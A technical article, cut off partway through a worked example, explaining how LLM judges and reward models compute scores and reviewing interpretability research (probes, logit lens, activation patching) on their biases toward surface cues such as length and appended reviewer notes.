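# Mechanistic interpretability of AI judges and reward models

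## What evaluator models compute and what explaining a score requires

An evaluator model is a language model that grades text, usually answers written by other language models. Developers use evaluator models to compare systems, pick the best of several candidate answers, and produce preference data and reward signals for training new models. Some evaluator models are judges, which receive a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and write a verdict. The verdict may be a score, a label or the name of the better of two answers. Others are reward models, in which a layer that returns a single number for an answer's quality replaces the output layer that normally predicts the next word.

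Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers record activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, then alter some of them and observe how the output changes. They developed most of these methods on models that generate text, to study behaviours such as refusing a request. Most work applying the methods to evaluator models dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is in preprints that no independent group has replicated.

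Interest in the subject comes largely from evaluator models' errors. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists surface cues, including length, tone and stated authorship, that change a judge's score but have no bearing on the answer's quality. A model trained on the scores also takes on the grader's preferences, and *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which introduces a software library for studying reward models, warns that training often amplifies them.

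In an invented example, a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 gives a 7 to a correct explanation of why ice floats on water. When someone appends the line "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" and changes nothing else, the judge gives a 5. Xu and colleagues used this line as one of their cues, and a two-point drop is plausible because notes of this kind lowered scores by 1.56 points on average with Llama-3.1-8B, the judge they examined most closely. The answer's explanation of ice is as good as before, so explaining the new score requires finding what in the network turned the note into a two-point drop.

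### How a judge arrives at a rating

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At the last position of the prompt, just before the rating, the output layer produces one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The judge then outputs the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

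Random drawing makes scores unstable. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, drew ten ratings per answer from each of twelve judges. Ratings from the steadiest judges matched the judge's own most frequent rating 70 to 80% of the time, and some judges managed only 40 to 50%. Always taking the most likely token removes the noise, but it also throws away everything else in the distribution. The expected rating keeps it. On a scale from 1 to K,

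E = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

where P(k) is the probability of the token for rating k, rescaled so that the K probabilities add up to one. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) gives the formula in this form and credits it to an earlier grading method, G-Eval. The rescaling matters because a model always assigns some probability to tokens that are not ratings at all.

For the answer about ice, suppose the judge gives probability 0.16 to "6", 0.40 to "7" and 0.24 to "8", with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. Dividing the three probabilities by their total, 0.80, gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the expected rating is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. With the note appended, the rescaled probabilities might be 0.15 for "4", 0.45 for "5", 0.30 for "6" and 0.10 for "7", for an expected rating of 5.35. The emitted score falls by 2, from 7 to 5, and the expected rating falls by 1.75.

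A gentler note might leave probabilities of 0.35 on "6", 0.45 on "7" and 0.20 on "8". The judge would still emit a 7, so an experimenter who recorded only emitted scores would report no effect, even though the expected rating had fallen from 7.1 to 6.85. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that two different distributions can share a most likely score, and that the expected value preserves more of the judge's assessment. The expected rating therefore suits interpretability experiments, where many edits produce small effects.

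The expected rating also tends to be more accurate than the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared them on two sets of answer pairs with labelled preferences, and the expected rating picked the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. This is partly because whole-number scores often tie. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, its most likely rating was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also reported that scoring from the distribution usually beats taking the top token. But the method needs a judge that puts its probability on the rating tokens. Girrbach and colleagues found that it failed for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned specifically for grading, because Prometheus did not follow the prompt's request for a bare rating.

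Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a score, so the score depends on that text as well as on the answer. Wang and colleagues found that this reasoning narrows the distribution of scores, so that the expected score and the most likely score are nearly the same. The reasoning also complicates interpretability because the answer now affects the score partly through text the judge wrote, which may not describe what happened inside the judge. Xu and colleagues use prompts without reasoning by default.

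The ice answer example uses pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge either scores both or picks the better one. The order of the answers can then influence the judge, so evaluators commonly run each pair in both orders and average the results.

### How a reward model arrives at a number

A reward model processes the question and the answer as a judge does, but the number comes from a much simpler last step. Let h be the activation vector at the final token of the answer. The reward is

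r = w · h + b

where w is a list of learned weights as long as h, b is a constant, and w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Under the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, developers discard the outputs at all earlier tokens, both in training and in use.

Nadaf studied Skywork-Reward, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, in which h has 4,096 entries. A smaller example with three entries shows the arithmetic. If w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = 0.2, an answer with h = (3, 1, 0.5) gets a reward of 1.5 − 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. A second answer with h = (2, 1.5, 0.5) gets 1 − 1.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

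Training uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The usual objective, the Bradley-Terry loss, is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the reward of the preferred answer, r₂ is that of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer above is the preferred one, the difference of 1.0 gives σ = 0.73 and a loss of 0.31; a difference of 3 would give a loss of 0.05. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding 10 to every reward would not change it, and the constant b cancels out.

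A reward of 1.7 therefore means little by itself, yet *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out that people use the trained model to score single answers. Scales also differ between models. The average gap between a preferred and a rejected answer ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 units in Skywork-Reward, depending on the kind of question, and from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, the other reward model in Nadaf's study. One can sensibly explain only a difference between rewards, for instance between those of the ice answer with and without the note.

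Nadaf argues that reward models are in some respects easier to study than text generators, because the quantity to explain is one number and w is a fixed direction to measure everything else against. This holds less well for ArmoRM, which scores 19 separate objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. It has no single w, so the library uses an average of the 19 instead.

### What lies between the text and the score

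Judges and reward models have the same internal architecture. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one. Each layer has many heads, and each head has its own learned rule for which positions to draw on. MLP layers work on one position at a time and transform the information already there. The final vector at each position is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers at that position.

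In the running example, the words of the note are at earlier positions than the rating. Only attention moves information between positions, so every path from "unhelpful" to the two-point drop in the rating passes through at least one attention head. A path may pass through many heads, with MLP layers transforming the information along the way.

Because the final vector is a sum, an analyst can multiply each term by w to calculate exactly how much each component contributed directly to the reward, a method called attribution. A related method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the residual stream partway through to see which rating the model would give if it stopped there. Both methods leave the computation unchanged. Neither measures what would happen if a component were missing, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones.

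A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to predict some label. They might collect the judge's activations at the last position from a thousand prompts with the note and a thousand without, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe's accuracy on held-out prompts indicates whether the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

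The remaining tools change the model's computation during a run. Ablation removes a component or a direction, usually by setting it to zero, to measure how the score changes. Activation patching copies an activation between two runs, here a clean run without the note and a run with it. Copying from the clean run into the run with the note shows whether restoring that activation is enough to raise the score from 5 back towards 7. Copying in the opposite direction shows whether the score of 7 depended on the clean value. Because the two prompts differ in length, the experimenter has to choose corresponding positions, such as the last one, or add a neutral line of the same length as the note to the clean prompt. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h during a run, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change.

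### Why changing the input is not enough

Most research on biased judges changes the prompt and records the change in the score, without examining the model's internals. For the ice answer, this shows that the note causes the drop, beyond reasonable doubt if the test is repeated over enough answers. It doesn't show how the note changes the model's computation to lower the score.

The note could lower the judge's score from 7 to 5 in at least three ways. It might lower the judge's internal estimate of the answer's quality. It might leave that estimate unchanged but lower the rating at a later stage, through a learned association between words like "unhelpful" and low numbers. Or the note's content might hardly matter, because the judge gives a lower score to any answer that ends in a stray line of commentary.

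Further input tests can narrow down the possible routes. Xu and colleagues also appended favourable notes, of the form "92% of reviewers found this helpful", and the average score from Llama-3.1-8B fell on all nine of their benchmarks, though by less than with unfavourable notes. That counts against simple deference to the majority and lends some support to the third route. But the first two routes can produce identical scores on every prompt anyone tries, and they need different repairs. If the quality estimate survives the note, one could read it out and ignore the rating, but if the note has corrupted it, no sound estimate is left to read at that point in the network.

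### Decodable, causally influential, actually used

Researchers who examine a model's internals can also mistake evidence for a weak claim for evidence for a strong one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims about information inside a judge. Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. It is causally influential if changing it changes the verdict. It is actually used if the judge relied on it to reach the verdict it gave.

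A toy reward model shows that an entry of h can encode the note or influence the reward without explaining why the note lowers the reward. Suppose one entry goes from 0 to 1 whenever the note is present, and its weight in w is 0. A probe will detect the note perfectly from that entry, but editing the entry cannot change the reward. Suppose another entry has a weight of −2 but stays at 0 whether or not the note is present. Setting it to 1 lowers the reward by two points, but the entry played no part in the note's effect. An entry accounts for the drop only if it has a weight of −2 and also goes from 0 to 1 when the note appears.

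Real networks have thousands of entries and dozens of layers, and each claim needs its own evidence. Showing decodability requires a probe that succeeds on prompts outside its training set and beats an identical probe trained on shuffled labels. The comparison is necessary because vectors with so many entries are easy to separate into groups even when the labels are random, as Jin and Harrasse point out in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*. Passing this test is still weak evidence about what determines the score. Xu and colleagues used activations to distinguish prompts with unfavourable cues from clean ones almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and they note that this works even where the cue left the score unchanged.

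It also matters what the probe decodes. A probe might decode the note from the activations, or it might decode the quality of the ice answer even after the score has dropped to 5. Mukherjee and Sitaram pursue the second kind of result, using human preference labels as a proxy for quality.

Showing that a direction causally influences the score requires intervening while the model runs. If adding a "bad reviews" direction to the model's activations on the clean prompt lowers the score from 7, and subtracting it on the prompt with the note raises the score from 5, the direction affects the score. Xu and colleagues found both effects, and random directions of equal length had effects at least ten times smaller. They conclude that the direction is sufficient to shift the score, but they do not claim that it is the pathway the judge ordinarily uses.

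Showing that the model actually uses the direction requires evidence from the unedited run. An experimenter would need to show that the note by itself shifts the activations along the direction, and by enough to account for the lost points. Resetting only that shift should restore a score near 7, and resetting everything else should keep the score near 5. The experimenter would also want to trace the path from the note's words through particular heads to the rating, using path patching, a form of activation patching restricted to chosen connections. Even then, a negative result is hard to interpret, because a component may have mattered in the original run even if removing it doesn't change the score. Nadaf points out that the residual stream carries redundant information, so parallel paths can compensate for a missing component.

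Mukherjee and Sitaram state that they have shown the first two claims but not the third. One of their results illustrates the gap between these claims. Across 39 judges, the depth at which a patch could first flip the verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that judge's verdicts. How early a patch can change a judge's decision appears to be separate from how much of the human preference a probe can recover from its activations.

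### What a good explanation should allow

Jin and Harrasse define a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the computation responsible for a behaviour and predicts how interventions will change it. The prediction requirement is demanding: someone who has explained the drop from 7 to 5 should be able to predict, before running the judge, which other answers will score lower because of the note and by roughly how much, including answers on subjects not used to build the explanation. For this reason, Xu and colleagues excluded three of their nine benchmarks from the fitting.

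The explanation should also support a targeted edit. Switching off the proposed route should return the ice answer's score to about 7 and leave the scores of answers without a note unchanged. An edit that raises every score by two points would also correct the ice answer's score, but it wouldn't explain what had lowered it.

Finally, the result must hold up against simpler explanations. A strong enough push in any direction disturbs a network, so the matching direction is compared with random directions of equal length. A damaged judge also gives different scores, so Xu and colleagues limited the strength of their edits. At least 93% of outputs had to remain valid, and the ranking of the answers had to hold up at least as well as it did when they rewrote the text to similar effect. They also tested directions taken from other biases, which moved the score less than the matching direction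 but more than a random one. This suggests that the effect of the note is partly specific to it and partly shared by several kinds of cue.

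## Probes that read a judgment from activations

If a classifier can predict human preferences from a judge's activations, its prediction can replace the judge's rating. Several groups have built graders this way since 2025. Most wanted cheaper or more accurate scores, and explaining the judge's verdicts was at best secondary. But their experiments provide much of the evidence that a judge's activations contain information about quality that its verdicts don't reflect.

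### How to train and test a probe

To read the quality of the ice answer, experimenters run the judge on the full grading prompt and stop where the rating would come next. They save the residual stream vector h at that last position from one chosen layer. They repeat this for perhaps a few thousand other answers that human raters have labelled good or bad. Then they fit a logistic regression,

P(good) = σ(u · h + c)

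where u and c play the same roles as w and b in a reward model. Training adjusts only u and c, so that the human labels become as probable as possible.

Experimenters often read the activation vector at the last position because the judge computes its rating there, but some average the vectors over all positions. To choose a layer, they can train a probe at each one and keep the best. They have to compare the probes on validation data, since choosing on the test answers would inflate the measured accuracy.

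The probe also needs a suitable baseline. An accuracy of 80% means little if the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time, and a single emitted rating is easy to beat because it is so coarse. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) used a stronger baseline. They had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters check solutions to maths problems by answering YES or NO. The baseline was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, and the probe read attention-head outputs at the same position of the same prompt. If a reviewer could check only 5% of the solutions, choosing them by the probe caught a larger share of the errors than choosing them by the YES probability in all six combinations of model and dataset. The improvement ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4.

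Unlike the baseline, the probe was trained on labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from fitting the dataset. When Gulati and Wunder tested a probe on a dataset it had not been trained on, it did worse than a probe trained on that dataset, for every model and in both directions. They had also changed the models' numerical precision and the maximum solution length, so the new problems may not be the only cause.

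### Which of two answers is better

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, worked with pairwise judging and wrote the verdict into the prompt themselves. After the two answers, the prompt continues with a sentence stating that the better one is Choice 1. A second copy of the prompt ends with Choice 2 instead. They ran the model on both copies and saved the vector at the final digit after the last layer, giving h₁ and h₂. The probe is

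P(answer 1 is better) = σ(u · d), with d = (h₁ − m₁) − (h₂ − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of h₁ and h₂ over the dataset. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels whatever the two copies share, such as the topic of the question. Subtracting the averages removes the trace of the digit itself, which is the same in every example.

Suppose each vector has two entries, with h₁ = (3, 1), m₁ = (2, 1), h₂ = (1, 2) and m₂ = (1.5, 1). Then d = (h₁ − m₁) − (h₂ − m₂) = (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1). If the trained u is (1, 0.5), then u · d = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability that answer 1 is better is about 0.73.

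The supervised version of the probe learns u from human preferences by logistic regression. The unsupervised version needs no preference labels to find its direction. It takes the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors d vary most across the dataset. This works only if the difference between a fitting and an unfitting verdict is the largest source of variation left after the subtractions. The two versions behave differently across layers, as one would expect from that requirement. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, supervised probes improved smoothly and levelled off 40 to 50% of the way through the network. Unsupervised probes stayed near an F1 of 0.5 and then jumped to about 0.8. (F1 balances false alarms against missed cases, and 1 is perfect.)

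Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations on which human raters agree with one another about 80% of the time, supervised and unsupervised probes both reached an F1 of roughly 0.8 and beat prompting. The comparison was reasonably strict, because the prompting baseline averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair. On six further datasets, covering the quality of summaries and stories and common-sense reasoning, unsupervised probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still, and in the Gemma 2 family they also beat fine-tuning the whole model on the same number of examples.

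In Llama 3.1 70B, the unsupervised probes transferred well to ROCStories, where the task is to pick the sensible ending of a short story. Probes from each of the other five datasets scored 0.98 or 0.99 there, while a supervised probe trained on news summaries scored 0.78. Most of the unsupervised directions also pointed nearly the same way (ignoring sign), while the supervised directions from different datasets were almost perpendicular. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a feature of judgment that doesn't depend on the task. But the supervised results also show that many unrelated directions can separate better answers from worse ones fairly well, which makes it less likely that any particular one is the direction the judge uses.

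### Scoring one answer at a time

Pointwise judging leaves more room for improvement, because emitted ratings often tie. Besides the expected rating, Girrbach and colleagues tested two ways to get a continuous score. One is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The other is the output of a linear probe on the residual stream at the position of the rating. They compared the methods on ten sets of answer pairs, counting how often the preferred answer got the higher score.

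The 1-to-10 ratings emitted by Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, were right 74% of the time on average, with ties broken at random. The probability of "yes" was right 76% of the time, the expected rating 80%, and the probe 79% or 80%, depending on its training data, so the probe was about as accurate as the expected rating. The probe helped more where the output probabilities were poor. The expected rating from Qwen3 14B was right only 64% of the time, ten points below its emitted rating, and the probe reached 78%. The probe also raised accuracy from 66% to 73% for Prometheus, the fine-tuned grader that didn't output a bare rating.

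A probe can rank two answers correctly without spacing their scores sensibly, and the probes did worse on spacing. With Phi-4, the correlation with reference ratings was 0.59 for emitted ratings but 0.46 or 0.47 for the probes. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause, because it pushes outputs towards 0 or 1.

They trained one version of each probe on preferences annotated by GPT-4, and another on data that counted answers by stronger models as good and answers by weaker models as bad. On the answer pairs, the two versions scored within a percentage point of each other. The second kind of label needs no annotation, but a probe trained on it could succeed by recognising the style of a strong model. Mukherjee and Sitaram examine that kind of shortcut in a larger probing study with controls for surface cues. The choice of labels made more difference when the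 task was to rank answers from 22 models. For Phi-4, the correlation with GPT-5-Mini's rankings was 0.43 with GPT-4's labels and 0.33 with the labels based on model strength, though the data labelled by GPT-4 came from the same collection of prompts as the test.

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, presented a method called LAGER at the NeurIPS conference that needs hardly any training. It applies the logit lens after every layer, at the position of the rating, and keeps only the logits of the rating tokens. If z_l(s) is the logit of rating s at layer l, with layer 0 standing for the token's starting vector, LAGER computes

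z(s) = a₀ z₀(s) + a₁ z₁(s) + … + a_L z_L(s)

The softmax of these combined logits gives a probability for each rating, and the score is the expected rating. Each layer has one weight a_l. Lai and colleagues either set every weight to 1/(L + 1) or tune the weights once per model on a small set of human ratings and reuse them for every task.

Suppose a middle layer assigns logits of (2, 2, 0) to the ratings 5, 6 and 7, an upper layer assigns (1, 3, 2) and the final layer assigns (0, 1, 4). Averaging the layers with equal weights gives logits of (1, 2, 2). The probabilities are about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the expected rating is 6.27. The final layer alone would give probabilities of about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, and an expected rating of 6.92.

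Lai and colleagues tested six open models on three benchmarks with human ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the human ratings, averaged over the benchmarks and over prompts with and without reasoning.

| Judge | Most likely rating | Expected rating | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
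| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

Tuned weights beat the expected rating for every judge, by 0.01 to 0.075. Equal weights did worse than the expected rating for InternLM3. Reasoning mostly did not help. In 14 of 18 comparisons, LAGER with tuned weights agreed better with people when the judge gave its rating directly, without reasoning.

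Lai and colleagues attribute the gains to evaluative information in the middle and upper layers. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, expected ratings read from roughly layers 20 to 30 agreed best with human judgments, and agreement dropped at the very top. Some of the improvement might come from averaging across layers alone. If early layers give nearly equal logits to every rating, including them shrinks the differences between the logits and flattens an overconfident distribution, regardless of what the middle layers contain. In the example above, dividing the final layer's logits by 3 and ignoring the other layers moves the score from 6.92 to 6.45. Testing LAGER against a final layer flattened this way would separate the two effects.

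### Predicting a larger judge's scores

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the activations of small models to predict the grades given by a much larger one. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on semantic consistency, logicality, informativeness, fluency and factuality. They treated these scores as the correct labels, gave the same grading prompts to four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained classifiers to predict the scores from those models' activations.

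The INSPECTOR system pools the vectors at each layer over the positions in the prompt, most often by averaging them. It compresses the result to 50 numbers, adds a few summary statistics and trains a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression. A search then picks the best combination of layers, pooling method and classifier for each aspect and dataset.

The classifiers predicted the exact score, from 1 to 5, with F1 values between 36 and 65%, compared with 6 to 49% for prompting the same models. Li and colleagues also reported performance of 80 to 90% at separating high scores (4 and 5) from low ones (1 to 3), but their detailed results range from 64 to 96%, and only 24 of the 60 values reach 80%.

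These figures come from little data. To balance the five scores, Li and colleagues discarded solutions until every score was as common as the rarest. Only 17 GSM8K solutions had a fluency score of 1, which left 85 examples, 17 of them for testing. The largest test set had 142 examples. The best result, 96.3% for fluency on MATH, is about what one mistake in 27 test examples would produce.

The baselines are also weaker than they look. After balancing, three of the five score levels count as low, so a classifier that always answered "low" would get an F1 of 45% by the weighted measure Li and colleagues use. RoBERTa, an older language model that they fine-tuned for comparison, scored between 44 and 47%, so it had apparently learned nothing. Before balancing, DeepSeek had given the top score to more than 80% of GSM8K solutions on every aspect. A small prompted model that gives mostly high scores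 does badly on the balanced data, whereas the probe learns the new balance from its training examples.

The strongest reason for caution is that performance dropped sharply when Li and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse. With Qwen3-1.7B, F1 on the high-or-low task was between 72 and 93% when training and test problems came from the same dataset, but between 24 and 63% when they came from different ones. Six of the ten transfer values are no better than always answering "low", though Li and colleagues call the two sets of results comparable.

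Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) take their results as support for the idea that grading text requires less capacity than writing it. The good results within each dataset fit that idea, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the probes pick up features that happen to correlate with high scores on one set of problems. The transfer test favours the simpler explanation.

Matching DeepSeek does not guarantee agreement with people either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks in Indic languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but judge-human agreement was only 58 to 66% of human-human agreement. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer, so the problem is probably worse for INSPECTOR's fluency scores than for its factuality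 scores.

### Whether a replacement for the verdict explains it

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their judges used the directions that the probes had found. They let the judge answer MT-Bench comparisons as usual, but after every layer they edited the vector at the last position,

h′ = h − ((h · u) / (u · u)) u

which removes the component along the probe direction u and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If the judge relied on that component, its verdicts should have become less accurate. Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, F1 changed by at most 0.03, for supervised and unsupervised probes alike. Maiya and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that their probes had found the features the judge uses.

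They offer two possible reasons. First, the activations have so many dimensions that several directions can classify the examples well, and a probe finds only one. Second, the probe uses the vector at the digit, after the experimenters have supplied a verdict, whereas a judge chooses the digit one position earlier. The probe may therefore be detecting whether a stated verdict fits the text before it, which need not be what produces a verdict.

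The experiment does not rule out a causal role for the direction, because Maiya and colleagues edited only the last position. They also used a direction fitted after the final layer at every earlier layer, where the same information might lie along a different direction. But their results do not show that the direction affects the verdict, even though the probe's outputs on MT-Bench match human judgments better than the verdicts do.

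A probe that outperforms the judge is also limited as an explanation, because it doesn't account for the verdicts it corrects. If a probe rates the ice answer equally highly with and without the note, its output doesn't reflect whatever lowered the judge's score by two points, and an explanation of the verdict would have to predict the 5.

Training the probe on the judge's own verdicts would remove this mismatch, but the probe could then succeed by detecting anything that correlates with those verdicts. Gulati and Wunder point out that a solution's correctness and the judge's opinion of it usually coincide, so a probe trained on correctness may be tracking either one. Researchers can distinguish the two only in cases where the judge is wrong.

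LAGER is closer to the judge's own computation because its sum includes the final-layer logits that determine the verdict. But the judge never converts its intermediate layers into ratings. Layer 25 passes a vector to layer 26, and the later layers can add to or cancel the information in it. If layer 25 implies a 7 and the final layer a 5, the later layers are a sensible place to look for the cause. LAGER combines the two ratings into a better score but does not show why they differ.

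Li and colleagues go further than the others and call INSPECTOR a more interpretable alternative to prompted judges. It is more transparent in some ways, since anyone can inspect the small models' activations, the final classifier is usually simple, and users get separate predictions for five named aspects. But DeepSeek supplied those aspects and their scores, so a probe that predicts a low logicality score from Qwen's activations doesn't show why DeepSeek gave a low score. The probe doesn't explain Qwen's own grades either, because its main claimed advantage is that its predictions differ from them.

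The inputs to the classifier are also hard to interpret. Each of the 50 compressed numbers mixes thousands of activations, typically averaged over the whole prompt, and Li and colleagues attach no meaning to individual numbers. Their analysis of the representations consists mainly of plots showing how accurately probes at each layer predict DeepSeek's scores, which is evidence that the scores can be decoded from the activations. The best layers also differ between datasets. For the exact semantic-consistency score, the best classifiers on all three datasets used Qwen3-1.7B, but they used layers 14 and 25 on GSM8K, layer 15 on MATH and layer 2 on GPQA. Chance may account for some of that spread because the test sets are so small. If it doesn't, the classifiers are using different information to predict the same score.

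## Whether the probe reads quality or surface cues

A probe trained on human preferences may have learned a shortcut. If the better explanation of why ice floats is usually the shorter one, the probe can do well by reading length from the judge's activations, even if they contain nothing about whether the physics is right. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that, for any classification task, it is difficult to train a classifier that uses no spuriously correlated features.

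Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on the activations of 50 judges from 21 model families and measured how much of the probes' success depended on surface cues.

### A benchmark built to mislead judges

The largest gap between probe and verdict was on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, designed 319 of these pairs to be adversarial, so that the worse answer tends to look better. For the largest group of adversarial pairs, they took the better answer from a weak model given the instruction, and the worse answer from a person or a stronger model given a similar but different instruction. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right.

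Because of this filter, judges that share ChatGPT's weaknesses should do badly on the adversarial pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges agreed with the labels on average 45.6% of the time across both answer orders, and 72% of the judges scored below chance. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the benchmark's easy pairs.

Averaging over the orders had lowered accuracy from 0.483. Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation is that a bias towards one position had partly masked a bias towards longer answers. A judge that always picks the first answer is right about half the time, but one that always picks the longer answer is usually wrong on these pairs.

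Mukherjee and Sitaram trained two kinds of probe for each judge. The lens probe receives one number per layer, the logit-lens verdict at that layer, so for a judge with 40 layers it has 40 weights and a constant. The residual-stream probe receives 48 numbers that summarise the residual stream where the judge gives its verdict. Both are logistic regressions that combine the two answer orders. On pairs left out of training, the lens probe reached 0.758 and the residual-stream probe 0.846. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same results.

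### The average over eight benchmarks

LLMBar is an extreme case, and results on the other seven benchmarks are more moderate. *RewardBench* (2024) and its successor, RewardBench 2, test reward models. *JudgeBench* (2024) contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench compare chatbot answers, PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety, and HH-RLHF covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the average accuracy of the 50 judges and the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers.

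| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
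| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

The residual-stream probe beat the order-averaged verdict by 0.096 on average, but most of that gap came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On the other six benchmarks, the probe averaged 0.669 and the verdict 0.644. On HH-RLHF, both probes did worse than the order-averaged verdict.

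Mukherjee and Sitaram report a headline gain of 0.117 for the lens probe over the verdict before order-averaging. Order-averaging alone gives a gain of 0.048 and needs neither a probe nor labels. The lens probe did beat the original verdict in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, with a median gain of 0.075.

Mukherjee and Sitaram describe all eight sets of labels as human, but some labels don't record what people preferred. JudgeBench's labels reflect objective correctness, because crowdsourced preferences are a poor guide on hard questions. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in judges, separates recorded human preferences from reference choices that a benchmark supplies, and puts JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench in the second category. On those sets, "agreement with humans" means agreement with the benchmark's reference choices.

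### Removing length from the activations

Shuffling the labels is a standard check on a probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends a related check, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that it must learn without help from the representation. When Mukherjee and Sitaram shuffled the labels, their probes' scores fell to about 0.5. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as to quality, so it can't show which of the two a probe had learned.

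To separate quality from surface cues, Mukherjee and Sitaram regressed out nine surface features, including length, position, lists, headers, bold text, code and digits. They used linear regression to predict each of the probe's inputs from the nine features, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on the remainder.

An invented example with one activation and one surface feature shows the effect. It uses six pairs of answers explaining why ice floats. The surface feature, L, is the length of answer A minus the length of answer B, in tens of words. The probe's only input is the activation x.

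| Pair | Better answer | L | x | Prediction of x from L | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | A | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | B | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
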